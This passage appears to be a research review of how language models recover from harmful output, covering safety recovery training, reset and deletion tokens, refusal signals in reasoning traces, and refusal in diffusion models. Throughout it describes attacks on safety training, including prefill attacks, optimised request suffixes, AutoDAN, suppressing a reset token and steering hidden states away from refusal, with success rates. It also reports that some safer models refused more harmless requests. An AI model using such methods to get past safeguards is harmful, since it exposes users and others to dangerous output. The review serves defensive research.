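In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how a model turns back, using harmless text. They asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and pushed each model's hidden states towards an unrelated subject at every token it wrote. They set the strength of the push so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another model then marked each place where the response explicitly started over, and scored each attempt.

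Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. Its last attempt was better than its first in about half of these, or 3.8% of all responses. For the four smaller models, the figure was below 1%. In one response about probability, Llama began by discussing standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation that still mentioned a law of optics. Without the push, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. The count leaves out responses that drifted back to the subject without an explicit restart.

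Llama might have restarted because of the disturbance in its hidden states or because of the off-topic text it had written. To find out, McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama the openings of off-topic responses without applying the push. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. Under the push, it had restarted 2% to 3% of the time, and about 50% of those restarts had succeeded. The text alone can therefore cause a restart. However, the openings came from responses in which Llama had later corrected itself, so it may restart less often after other off-topic text.

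A restart also helped keep the rest of the response on topic while the push continued. The continuation scored 8.7 with no relevant text before it, 30.4 after an ordinary relevant passage as long as the correction, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The tendency to continue recent text, which can sustain a harmful answer, can therefore sustain a recovery too. That tendency explains only about half of the improvement after a correction, since the ordinary passage raised the score about half as much.

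Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the response stayed the same. Harmful answers may be easier to correct, because the model can refuse without finding a right answer.

### How small chances add up

Even a model that seldom turns back at any given point may do so eventually. Suppose it has a 5% chance of turning back after each harmful sentence. The share of harmful starts that remain unrecovered after 20 sentences is

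0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

About 64% of the responses recover, but many do so late. About half are still harmful after 13 sentences, by which time the user may have most of what they asked for.

The calculation assumes that every response has the same chance of recovering at each sentence and that this chance never changes. If half of the harmful starts have a 10% chance per sentence and the other half have no chance, the average chance after the first sentence is still 5%, but 56% remain unrecovered after 20 sentences. If every response starts with a 5% chance that shrinks by a fifth with each further sentence, as it might if harmful text becomes entrenched, 78% remain unrecovered. Researchers therefore have to let responses continue to learn how many recover.

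### Training a model to turn to a refusal

In 2024 Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on what they called safety recovery examples. Each example combines a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal. The training objective is to minimise

α · average[−log P(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)] + (1 − α) · average[−log P(answer | harmless request)]

The first term trains the model to refuse with the harmful tokens already in place, without rewarding it for writing them. The second term uses the model's own earlier answers to harmless requests to keep its ordinary behaviour from changing. The researchers set α to 0.2 and used 256 harmful requests. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise k was a random number from 1 to 100.

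The training cut the attack success rate from 42.1% to 2.8% when 5 harmful tokens were prefilled, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when 40 were. It also changed the model's predictions well beyond the first few tokens of harmful answers. The model did only slightly worse on one test of general usefulness, where a judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

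Protection against other attacks was less complete. The success rate of attacks that add optimised text to the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, and the rate for repeated sampling with different settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, though often less so than before.

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) combine recovery examples with training that makes harmful answers less likely. They argue that direct preference optimization stops strengthening refusals too soon, because its updates shrink as the gap between the refusal and the harmful answer grows. In their combined objective, the pressure towards refusal doesn't depend on that gap. A further version gives extra weight to tokens that mark a change of course, such as "However". They report that attacks succeeded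 much less often on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, particularly prefill attacks and attacks that add text to the request.

### Harmful text in the middle of a response

Recovery examples place the harmful text at the start, but harmful text can also follow a safe opening. In 2026 Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of training Llama-2-7B-Chat further. These are the attack success rates with 25 or 100 harmful tokens, placed either at the start or after part of a refusal:

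| Further training | 25 at start | 25 after refusal | 100 at start | 100 after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Harmful openings | 3.8% | 18.4% | 20.9% | 34.3% |
| Inserted harmful text | 6.5% | 2.7% | 21.2% | 5.9% |

Training on more plain refusals provides a control that the 2024 results lacked. It barely helps once a response contains harmful text, so the benefit of recovery examples comes from showing the model how to turn back. Much, but not all, of that ability carries over to the middle of a response.

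To train on inserted text, Lyu and colleagues cut each refusal at 32 random positions and added 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each. They then chose the version from which the model was most inclined to continue harmfully, using the margin

Φ = average log P(harmful continuation) − highest average log P(refusal opening)

Both averages are per token, and the second term uses whichever of four short refusal openings is most likely under the model. Training then raises the probability of the full refusal after the chosen insertion. The most difficult position can change as the model learns.

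This training reduced the success rate for 25 inserted tokens from 18.4% to 2.7%, but when the harmful text came first, the model did slightly worse than the one trained on harmful openings. The trade-off was larger for Gemma-2-9B. Training on insertions lowered its rate for inserted text from 13.2% to 0.3% but raised its rate for harmful openings from 7.1% to 13.8%. Training on both kinds of example would be an obvious next step.

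Longer harmful openings remained a problem. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on harmful openings of exactly 50 tokens, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time with 25-token openings and 4.2% with 50-token openings, but 20.6% with 75 tokens and 29.0% with 100. This suggests that the model's ability to turn back was partly limited to openings no longer than those in its training. Training on openings of random length, as Qi and colleagues did, may reduce this problem. All these rates are probably too high because, as in Lyu and colleagues' insertion experiment, responses were judged by searching for refusal phrases.

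### Discarding the response and starting again

When a model starts a harmful response and then refuses, the harmful opening stays in the response. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a special reset token after a harmful opening. When the token appears, the software returns only the text that follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's context, so it can still affect the new response.

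Training has two stages. The first uses requests that have both a safe and a harmful response. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, finds an opening of the harmful response that is already unsafe, and supervised fine-tuning minimises

−log P(reset token, safe response | request, harmful opening) − log P(safe response | request)

The second stage uses direct preference optimization to teach the model when to reset. In some pairs, the preferred response opens harmfully, resets and ends safely, while the rejected response stays harmful. In others, the preferred response is safe throughout, while the rejected one opens safely, resets and turns harmful. Both responses in a pair share the same opening, so its probability cancels out of the comparison, and preferring a response that recovers doesn't directly reward the model for opening harmfully.

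Llama-3-8B reset in only 0.2% of its responses to the safety tests after the first stage, but in 49.9% after the second. On 1,033 test requests, 1.5% of its final responses were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for a version trained on the same data without resets. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 6.1% and 10.8%. Llama Guard 2 also judged these responses, so any kind of harm it fails to detect could be missing from both the training and the test.

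Llama reset far more often than the other version responded unsafely, so many of its resets were probably unnecessary. On the safety tests, resetting delayed the first useful token by about a second and reduced the rate of useful output by about 12%. Slightly lowering the reset token's score recovered most of the lost speed with similar safety, but lowering it a lot doubled the share of unsafe responses. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset.

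Resetting worked especially well against prefill attacks, cutting their success rate on Llama from 85.0% to 2.6%. Zhang, Chi and colleagues also designed an attack that adds text to the request, searching for wording that both draws out a harmful answer and suppresses the reset token. It succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 73.0% against the version without resets.

AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites requests in the style of handmade jailbreaks, was more effective. It succeeded 37.0% of the time even though Llama reset in 84.5% of its responses. Only 15.5% of responses had no reset, so at least 21.5% of all responses must have been harmful even after a reset. Resetting doesn't remove the request that caused the harmful answer, so the model may answer it harmfully again.

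### Rewriting only the harmful part

*Backtracking for Safety* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes BSAFE, a method that has the model correct a harmful sentence and keep the rest of its response. The model writes a token that identifies the kind of violation, repeats the harmful passage exactly, writes a second token, and then gives a safe replacement before continuing. Each kind of violation has its own token, so a developer can make one kind of correction more or less likely without changing the others. For example, the developer of a medical research service might turn off corrections for medical advice.

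The researchers used Gemma-2-27B to write 128,000 questions and answers in which harmful passages could appear anywhere, along with replacements for those passages. They then tested the method on 100 responses that began helpfully and turned harmful. Gemma-2-9B kept writing harmful text in 52% of cases without the method and 9% with it.

A model trained to reset did so in 45% of cases. This seems to favour rewriting by a wide margin, but the 45% may be weak evidence about the reset token. Sel, Li and colleagues attribute the reset method in this comparison to Qi and colleagues, whose recovery examples teach a model to add a refusal rather than delete anything.

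Sel, Li and colleagues also used BSAFE to test Qi and colleagues' method for protecting the first five tokens during fine-tuning. After they fine-tuned a BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples with that protection, only 5.3% of ordinary harmful requests succeeded. When a harmful start was already in place, 80.3% succeeded, because protecting the opening had not protected the model's ability to recover. They then protected every position where the original model gave the correction tokens a combined probability above 1%, and the success rate with a harmful start fell to 7.7%.

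Scores on two mathematics tests hardly changed after BSAFE training, but later researchers found that the training made answers in ordinary conversation worse. A judge preferred a standard model's answers to a BSAFE-trained model's 71.8% of the time. The researchers blamed the training data, which contained generic questions and weak answers.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

That later work, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), replaces the repeated passage with a command to delete the last X tokens. The model names the kind of violation, gives the command, and then continues. The software removes the tokens from what the user sees, but they stay in the model's context, as with a reset.

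In the first stage of training, which is supervised, the researchers insert harmful passages into good, safe answers and train the model to delete each passage and return to the original answer. They made 300,000 examples this way. Since the original answers come from the model being trained, the method largely avoids BSAFE's loss of quality. A judge preferred the new model's answers 49.4% of the time and the standard model's 50.6%.

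In the second stage, the model writes its own responses and another language model, the critic, looks for harmful passages. The reward depends on what the model did about them:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe, with no deletion | +1 |
| Harmful, with no deletion | −1 |
| Deletes harmful text and continues safely and usefully | +1 |
| Deletes harmful text but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes harmless text | −0.5 |

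These rewards determine when the model should delete a passage. Let q be the chance that the critic will judge the passage harmful, and suppose that any correction would succeed. The average reward is q − 0.5(1 − q) for deleting the passage and (1 − q) − q for keeping it, so deleting is better when q is above 3/7, or about 43%. A successful correction also earns the same reward as a response that was safe throughout, so the model has no direct incentive to avoid writing harmful text that it will delete.

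Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, mattered most for harm the model produced itself. On harmful requests from a collection of real conversations, standard Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models gave harmful responses 24% to 28% of the time. Supervised training reduced this to 14% to 17%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 1% or 2%. When the researchers instead inserted harmful text in the middle of a response, the standard models' rate was 68% to 81%. Supervised training alone reduced it to 3% to 6%, and reinforcement learning added almost nothing. A model can therefore learn to recover from harmful text that someone else inserted while still often failing to recover from its own, and tests that use only inserted text would miss this difference.

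When Sel, Keshava and colleagues prevented one trained model from using its deletion commands, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1% to 18%, close to the standard model's 24%. When they blocked deletion only in the middle of a response, the rate was 7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from correcting harmful text, though blocking the commands may exaggerate this because the model had learned to write with deletion available.

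The method also reduced the reported success rate of attacks that add optimised text to the request, from 36.5% to 4.3% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 4.7% on another. The starting rates exactly match the figures Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. If the comparison reuses those figures, part of the improvement could come from using different models.

Training each model took about 800 hours on a single high-end chip, 550 of them for reinforcement learning. Scores on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed about the same. The critic didn't have to be very accurate. Models trained with one that was right 82% of the time, rather than about 98%, gave harmful responses to 2% to 4% of the harmful requests. Each correction saved about 73 tokens compared with BSAFE, or roughly three seconds on a hosted model.

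### Text that has already reached the user

Deletion protects a user only from text that hasn't been shown yet. Many chat services display each response as the model writes it, so Sel, Keshava and colleagues rely on a small buffer that holds back the newest tokens. If the buffer holds 20 tokens and the model deletes 60, then 40 of them have already appeared on the screen. The service can remove those 40, but the user may have already read or saved them. A longer buffer would catch more harmful text, but it would also lengthen the delay before text appears.

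An attack success rate based on the final text doesn't count anything the user saw before the deletion. A better test would also record how many harmful tokens left the buffer. Deletion offers even less protection with an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model can read the discarded text or block the deletion command. In the work by Zhang, Chi and colleagues, and in the work on BSAFE and its successor, the provider controls the software around the model.

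When a model reasons before it answers, harmful text may first appear in the reasoning, and *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes training that targets recovery there.

### Comparison with human self-repair

Several of these methods resemble the way people correct their speech. A model that turns to a refusal leaves its mistake in place, as a speaker does when correcting a word aloud. But spoken corrections usually fit the grammar of what came before, whereas recovery examples can jump from half a harmful sentence to a refusal. This abruptness may be useful, because models tend to delay refusal until a sentence ends, and examples that break off at random positions train them to refuse mid-sentence.

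Deleting text from a buffer is more like blocking a slip before saying it, as Motley and colleagues' participants seemed to do. The buffer gives the model something like the interval a speaker has between planning a phrase and saying it. A command to delete a given number of tokens is more exact than a spoken correction, where the listener has to work out which words are being replaced.

A harmful passage may also keep affecting a model after the model deletes it, because the passage is still in its context. Similarly, people who misread a garden-path sentence often keep part of the misreading after they correct it. The deleted passage could help the model avoid repeating the harm, or it could make a later harmful answer more likely.

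## Models that reason first and models that write out of order

An ordinary chat model writes the opening words of its answer first. If those words largely determine whether the response is harmful, the reason could be that they are written first, so everything later depends on them, or that they are at the start of the answer, where refusals usually go. Two other kinds of model help separate these explanations. A reasoning model reasons at length before it answers, so its first tokens aren't part of the answer. A diffusion language model can write the end of a response before the beginning.

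### Refusal signals in a reasoning trace

A reasoning model begins its turn with a reasoning trace, closes the trace with special tokens, and then writes the answer. Its chance of refusing is an average over all the traces it might write:

P(refusal | prompt) = Σ P(trace | prompt) · P(refusal | prompt, trace)

If the prompt determines the outcome, the last factor is close to the same value, either 0 or 1, for nearly every trace. If the trace determines it, the factor is close to 0 for some traces and close to 1 for others. If the outcome is still undetermined when the answer begins, the factor is well between 0 and 1 even given the whole trace.

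Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, followed two signals through the traces of six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Each layer of these models has an attention part, made up of attention heads, followed by an MLP, which processes each position separately. Probes on the output of either part distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones at every position tested, though less well inside the trace than at its edges.

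The second signal measures how far the model leans towards the vocabulary of refusal:

R = log [P(refusal words) / P(compliance words)]

The researchers calculated R before and after each MLP, as if the hidden state at that point were the final one. For each layer, they subtracted the average increase for harmless requests from the average increase for harmful ones, then summed the differences across layers. The total stayed low a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning trace. It jumped to a median of 16.8 just before the first word of the answer, compared with 13.9 at the same place with reasoning switched off.

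Some of this jump is expected, because "sorry" is an unlikely next word halfway through a piece of reasoning even if the answer is certain to be a refusal. Three alternative versions of the score gave the same pattern in the two models tested, so the particular choice of words probably doesn't explain it. But a low score inside the trace still doesn't show that the outcome is undecided.

An intervention in the same study suggests that it often isn't. Weng and colleagues ran matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests and, just before the answer, copied attention outputs from the harmful run into the harmless one. Without reasoning, this raised Qwen3-8B's refusals of the harmless requests from 11 to 39 out of 100, and Gemma4-12B's from 14 to 58. After a reasoning trace, the same kind of change raised them only from 7 to 9 and from 8 to 9, respectively, probably because the model could still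 read the finished trace, which pointed towards an ordinary answer. Qwen3.5-9B hardly changed in either condition, so the contrast appeared in only two models.

Other evidence also suggests that models recognise harm and prepare a refusal at different times. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes a way of turning the internal states of medical language models into words. Concern about safety appeared while the model was still reading 11 of 14 requests that it later refused, and in none of 20 harmless ones. It also appeared in six harmful requests that the model went on to answer. Explicit refusal appeared mostly at the start of the answer.

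### Whether the refusal signal rises or falls

An earlier result seems to suggest the opposite. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the traces of a range of reasoning models. In models that often gave harmful answers, the predicted chance of refusal rose, levelled off at a high value, and then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens before the answer. They called this drop a refusal cliff.

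They traced the drop in the probe's score to a small number of attention heads. Switching off about 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. They also used the size of the drop to choose training examples. Further training a Llama-based model on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000, cut the attack success rate on one set of requests from 32.0% to 5.0%. Training on all the examples cut it to 2.5%.

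The two studies are compatible. Weng and colleagues followed reasoning traces only in Qwen models, and Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff in Qwen3's reasoning models, where the score sometimes rose at the end of the trace. The measurements also differ. The cliff probe was trained on refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, so it can't distinguish a coming refusal from the harmfulness of the request. Its high plateau may reflect the same harmfulness that Weng and colleagues could detect throughout the trace. If so, the drop would resemble what Zhao, Huang and colleagues saw in ordinary chat models. When those models accepted a harmful request, their hidden states looked harmful at the end of the request but compliant by the end of the prompt. Testing this would require taking both measurements on the same models.

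### How early the trace settles the outcome

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes on the hidden states of four open-weight reasoning models at the first token of the reasoning trace. The probes predicted, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95, whether the model would refuse in its final answer. The first token itself predicted almost nothing, so the information came from the hidden state.

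To see when the outcome settles, the researchers cut each trace at several points and sampled eight answers from each cut. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that are refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. The average was already below 0.2 when they kept just the first 20% of the trace. If every cut were equally uncertain, 0.2 would mean a split of about 95 to 5.

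That measure could miss reversals, where the answers are all refusals at one cut and all compliant at a later one, so a second test looked for them. Language models labelled each sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Wherever the lean changed, the researchers sampled 100 answers from before and after the change. About 74% of the changes came when at least 95% of the answers already went one way, and most changes had little effect on the answers. Much of the reasoning that reads like weighing the request therefore comes after the outcome has settled.

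Reasoning still changes how models respond to some requests. When Ri and colleagues compared each model with and without reasoning, the usual outcome differed for up to 30% of requests. Reasoning did not make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, focused on requests of this kind. They generated five traces for each of 1,946 requests and five answers from each trace, then scored each answer's compliance from 0 to 1. Scores varied much less among answers that shared a trace than among answers that shared only a request. For GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, the average standard deviation within a trace was 0.003.

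They then selected requests whose outcome varied widely between traces but hardly at all within one. The threshold for variation between traces corresponds to a refusal rate between about 25% and 75%, if every score is 0 or 1. For 32 such requests, they resampled the rest of the response after each sentence. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate the larger model's traces), the outcome often settled within the first sentence. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model also distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually, perhaps because its developers had trained it to reason about safety rules in its trace.

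So for many requests, the prompt determines whether the response will be harmful, and for many of the rest, an early part of the reasoning trace does. For the distilled Llama model, the critical window on these selected requests is about one sentence long and comes hundreds of tokens before the answer.

The first token of the trace can affect whether the answer is harmful. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. Both kinds had similar activity along directions associated with refusal while reading a harmful request, but in the reasoning models this activity fell sharply at the first token of the trace. The reasoning models nearly always begin with a word such as "Okay", even when they eventually refuse, so the fall alone doesn't determine the outcome. Still, forcing the first word to be "Safety"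 cut harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in a Qwen-based one.

The researchers also trained an artificial token for the same purpose. At the start of the trace, it lowered the rates to 2.2% and 4.8%. A token trained in the same way for the start of the prompt left them at 41.9% and 64.9%, higher than with no token. The token therefore helped where the model begins to write, but not earlier in the sequence. The safer models also refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous. In the Qwen-based model, the share refused rose from 13.2% to 37.2%.

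### Steering with the reasoning fixed, removed or rewritten

If the trace carries the outcome, changing a model's hidden states should work poorly while an old trace stays in place. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested this on the distilled Llama model with 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered the model, shifting its hidden states away from refusal along the refusal direction, and varied what happened to the reasoning:

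| Reasoning in place | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

Under steering, the model still refused in most of its answers when its original reasoning was kept fixed, but in almost none when it could write new reasoning. The new reasoning kept about half of its effect after the steering stopped, so the text alone caused part of the change.

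The figures also show that the text and the hidden states reinforce each other. Steering alone changed the outcome for at most 39 requests, and the new reasoning alone did so for at most 48. Even with no overlap, that makes 87, so at least 7 of the 94 needed both changes. In this model, the prompt produces a tendency in the hidden states, the trace turns that tendency into text, and the answer depends on both, so the decision to refuse isn't located at a single point that an intervention can switch.

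The 70% is harder to interpret. The researchers take it as evidence that the original reasoning was maintaining the refusal, but they don't report how often the model complied when it had neither reasoning nor steering. Removing the reasoning may by itself account for some of the 70%. Removing reasoning can also increase refusals, as Yin and colleagues found when they cut it short in models with a refusal cliff. A reasoning trace seems to make whichever outcome it has been heading for more likely, so removing it makes that outcome less likely.

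Yang, Meier and colleagues studied one model, and they did not test which sentences in the traces mattered. Ethical reasons tended to appear in the original traces and not in the steered ones, but they may accompany a refusal without causing it. Yamaguchi and colleagues provide some support from other models. Removing a refusal direction made four reasoning models comply more often, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and typically lowered the reasoning models' scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

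### Training a model to recover from its own reasoning

A model can still give a safe answer after its reasoning trace has turned harmful, and *Self-ReSET* describes a way to train models to do so. During training, Qwen3Guard-Stream checks each trace the model writes in response to a request. When it flags a trace as unsafe, the software cuts the trace at the first flagged token and stores the unfinished reasoning. The store holds 256 of these unfinished traces, and new ones replace the oldest, so the collection reflects the model's current mistakes.

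The model then writes 16 continuations of each stored trace, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely. A continuation gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is safe and, for a harmless request, isn't a refusal. Otherwise it gets 0. Traces whose 16 continuations all get the same reward provide no training signal and are excluded.

Training used 3,000 requests, half of them harmful. To test recovery, the researchers started models partway through unsafe reasoning and counted how many final answers were safe. The table compares the original models with two trained versions, one by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other by the new method:

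| Model and length of unsafe reasoning | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 50 tokens | 7.5% | 56.6% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, full trace | 2.8% | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| Distilled Llama-8B, 50 tokens | 17.9% | 52.8% | 82.1% |
| Distilled Llama-8B, full trace | 13.0% | 22.0% | 63.4% |
| Distilled Qwen-7B, 50 tokens | 13.7% | 31.3% | 74.8% |
| Distilled Qwen-7B, full trace | 8.4% | 11.5% | 39.7% |

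A rival method, which trains on fixed unsafe openings written in advance, reached 60.4% and 40.6% for Qwen3-8B. This agrees with the result on deletion commands, where training on a model's own mistakes reduced harm that training on inserted text had not reduced. Recovery also became rarer in these tests as the unsafe reasoning grew longer, steeply in the distilled Qwen model and only slightly in Qwen3-8B, but training can remove most of this effect.

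With this method, Qwen3-8B still answered 96.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 98.8%, and its mathematics scores stayed about the same. On ordinary jailbreak prompts from one collection, its share of safe answers rose from 56.0% to 95.1%.

It was weaker where the harm was hard to see. On test traces that introduced the harmful aim gradually within reasonable-looking steps, the two distilled models gave safe answers only 23.5% and 37% of the time, though the original models gave none. The monitor may be partly responsible, because the model can be trained only on what the monitor catches, and it missed about a third of the unsafe pieces of reasoning. When it did flag a piece, it was right 94% of the time. The reward also doesn't depend on the trace itself, so harmful detail can remain in the reasoning, where anyone running an open-weight model can read it.

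### Filling in tokens in any order

A reasoning model generates its trace before its answer, and the trace also comes first on the page. In a diffusion language model, the order in which tokens are written need not match their order on the page. The model starts with a response of all blanks, called masks. At each denoising step it predicts a token for every blank at once, using everything already in place on both sides. It then commits some of its predictions, usually the most confident ones, and leaves the other positions blank for the next step. In the standard version, a committed token never changes.

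A model that writes out of order, when asked about breaking into a house, might first write "illegal" in the middle of the response, then "sorry" near the start, and only later the words between them. "Early" can therefore mean an early step or an early position. Shallow alignment, which depends on the first few tokens in left-to-right models, could depend on either one here.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, studied two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, each in a base version and a chat version with safety training. When the chat versions refused on their own, typical refusal words appeared early in both the generation process and the text, within the first 8% of steps and the first 2% to 8% of token positions.

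To separate them, the researchers placed a short phrase in the blank response before the first step. They gave the chat models a phrase of agreement and the base models a phrase of refusal, and they moved the phrase to different places in a response of 128 tokens. These are the attack success rates:

| Where the phrase stood | LLaDA chat, agreement | Dream chat, agreement | LLaDA base, refusal | Dream base, refusal |
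|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| Start | 93.9% | 74.1% | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| 12.5% of the way in | 71.9% | 31.6% | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| 25% | 51.1% | 20.5% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 5.1% | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| 75% | 29.7% | 5.1% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

In every column, the phrase of agreement had some effect even three quarters of the way in. Wang, Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that early steps matter whatever the position, and call it shallow-step alignment. Position also mattered a great deal. For the LLaDA chat model, placing the phrase at the 75% mark multiplied the odds of a harmful response by about 32, and moving it to the start multiplied them by a further factor of about 37. For Dream, the two factors were about 3 and 53.

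The phrase may also have worked partly by influencing the text just after it. In one of the study's examples, the response opens with a refusal and turns harmful only after the inserted phrase, much as in Lyu and colleagues' insertion experiment with left-to-right models. A phrase near the end leaves less room for harmful text to follow, which would lower the success rate even if it influenced that text just as strongly.

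### When a refusal token comes too late

A second experiment varied the step at which the researchers intervened. At that step, they checked whether a refusal word was the model's first choice for any blank. If so, they committed it there, and otherwise they left the response alone. In the base models, intervening in the first few steps reduced harmful responses, but intervening after about step 8 did little. In the chat models, the benefit faded by about steps 16 to 32.

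The decline fits the idea that later commitments have less left to influence, but timing isn't the only factor. As the blanks fill up, fewer of them have a refusal word as their first choice, so the intervention probably happened less often at later steps. The remaining blanks may also have been further from the opening.

LLaDA had usually come close to refusing before it gave an unsafe response. In 98% of unsafe responses, a refusal word was at some point the model's first choice for one of the first 16 positions, but the model wrote one in only 4.1%. It wrote one in 98% of safe responses. Refusal words remained a first choice for an average of 7 steps in unsafe responses and 21 in safe ones. A diffusion model can rank a refusal word first for several steps and then drop it without writing it. A left-to-right model has no close equivalent, because it writes one of its candidates for the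 next position at every step.

Wang, Shi and colleagues tried committing a refusal word to the response whenever the refusal signal was strong enough for three steps in a row. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream. Most of LLaDA's harmful responses remained, so a brief refusal signal doesn't mean a small intervention would have prevented the harmful response.

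### Revising an answer after it has formed

Even when a model's answer is still blank, the text around it may already determine how the model will fill it. Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, tested this with questions unrelated to harm. They let three diffusion models write reasoning and an answer over 32 steps, and supplied the evidence needed for the right answer only at step 20. At step 24 they either changed nothing, blanked the answer, or blanked both the answer and the reasoning, and then let the model finish.

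On 150 multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 41.3% when the response was left unchanged, 55.6% when only the answer was rewritten, and 96.7% when both the reasoning and the answer were rewritten. The old reasoning had kept the models from using the evidence they were given. Without that evidence, rewriting both parts gave an accuracy of only 33.6%. When the evidence was false, models that rewrote both parts followed it 90% of the time.

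Moving reasoning between responses confirmed this. When Liao and Li took reasoning that a model had written under false evidence and put it into a response with the correct evidence, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 54.0%. The same tokens in a scrambled order had much less of the expected effect. They also could not trace the effect to a few words. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy was 70% when they blanked the three quarters of the reasoning tokens that most affected the answer, and 99% when they blanked all the reasoning tokens.

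The effect depends on the model. When the questions had no answer choices, new reasoning raised the share of exact answers from 8% to 54% in LLaDA and from 4% to 67% in iLLaDA, a newer version, but only from 65% to 66% in Dream. LLaDA also committed to its answers earlier on arithmetic problems. It had committed 78% of them by the second step, before writing most of the working that was supposed to lead to them, compared with only 22% for Dream.

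Harmful responses may behave differently, because a refusal doesn't need new evidence. But the steering experiment on the distilled Llama model had much the same result. In both cases, intervening on the answer alone had a limited effect while the old reasoning stayed, and the effect was much larger when the model could rewrite the reasoning.

### Order of commitment and place in the text

In reasoning models, whether the response becomes harmful is often settled in the first part of the reasoning trace, and sometimes before the trace begins, so the order in which the model writes explains the outcome better than the answer's opening words do. The strong refusal signal at the start of the answer is better understood as the model preparing to write a refusal that its earlier text has already made likely.

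Position mattered more in the diffusion experiments. Among phrases that were all present from the first step, those at the opening had by far the greatest effect. One plausible reason is that both models learned from human text, where an opening is a better guide to what follows than a phrase near the end is to what came before. Safety training adds to this effect because nearly all the refusals in it come at the start of the response.

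The order in which a model commits tokens is still the more general explanation, because a token can influence only what the model commits after it, wherever the token stands in the text. Its position then affects how strong that influence is. The comparison is incomplete because no experiment here inserted the same phrase at different steps while keeping its position fixed. Inserting one refusal phrase at the start of the response at steps 1, 8 and 32, whether or not the model already favoured it, would measure the effect of order directly.
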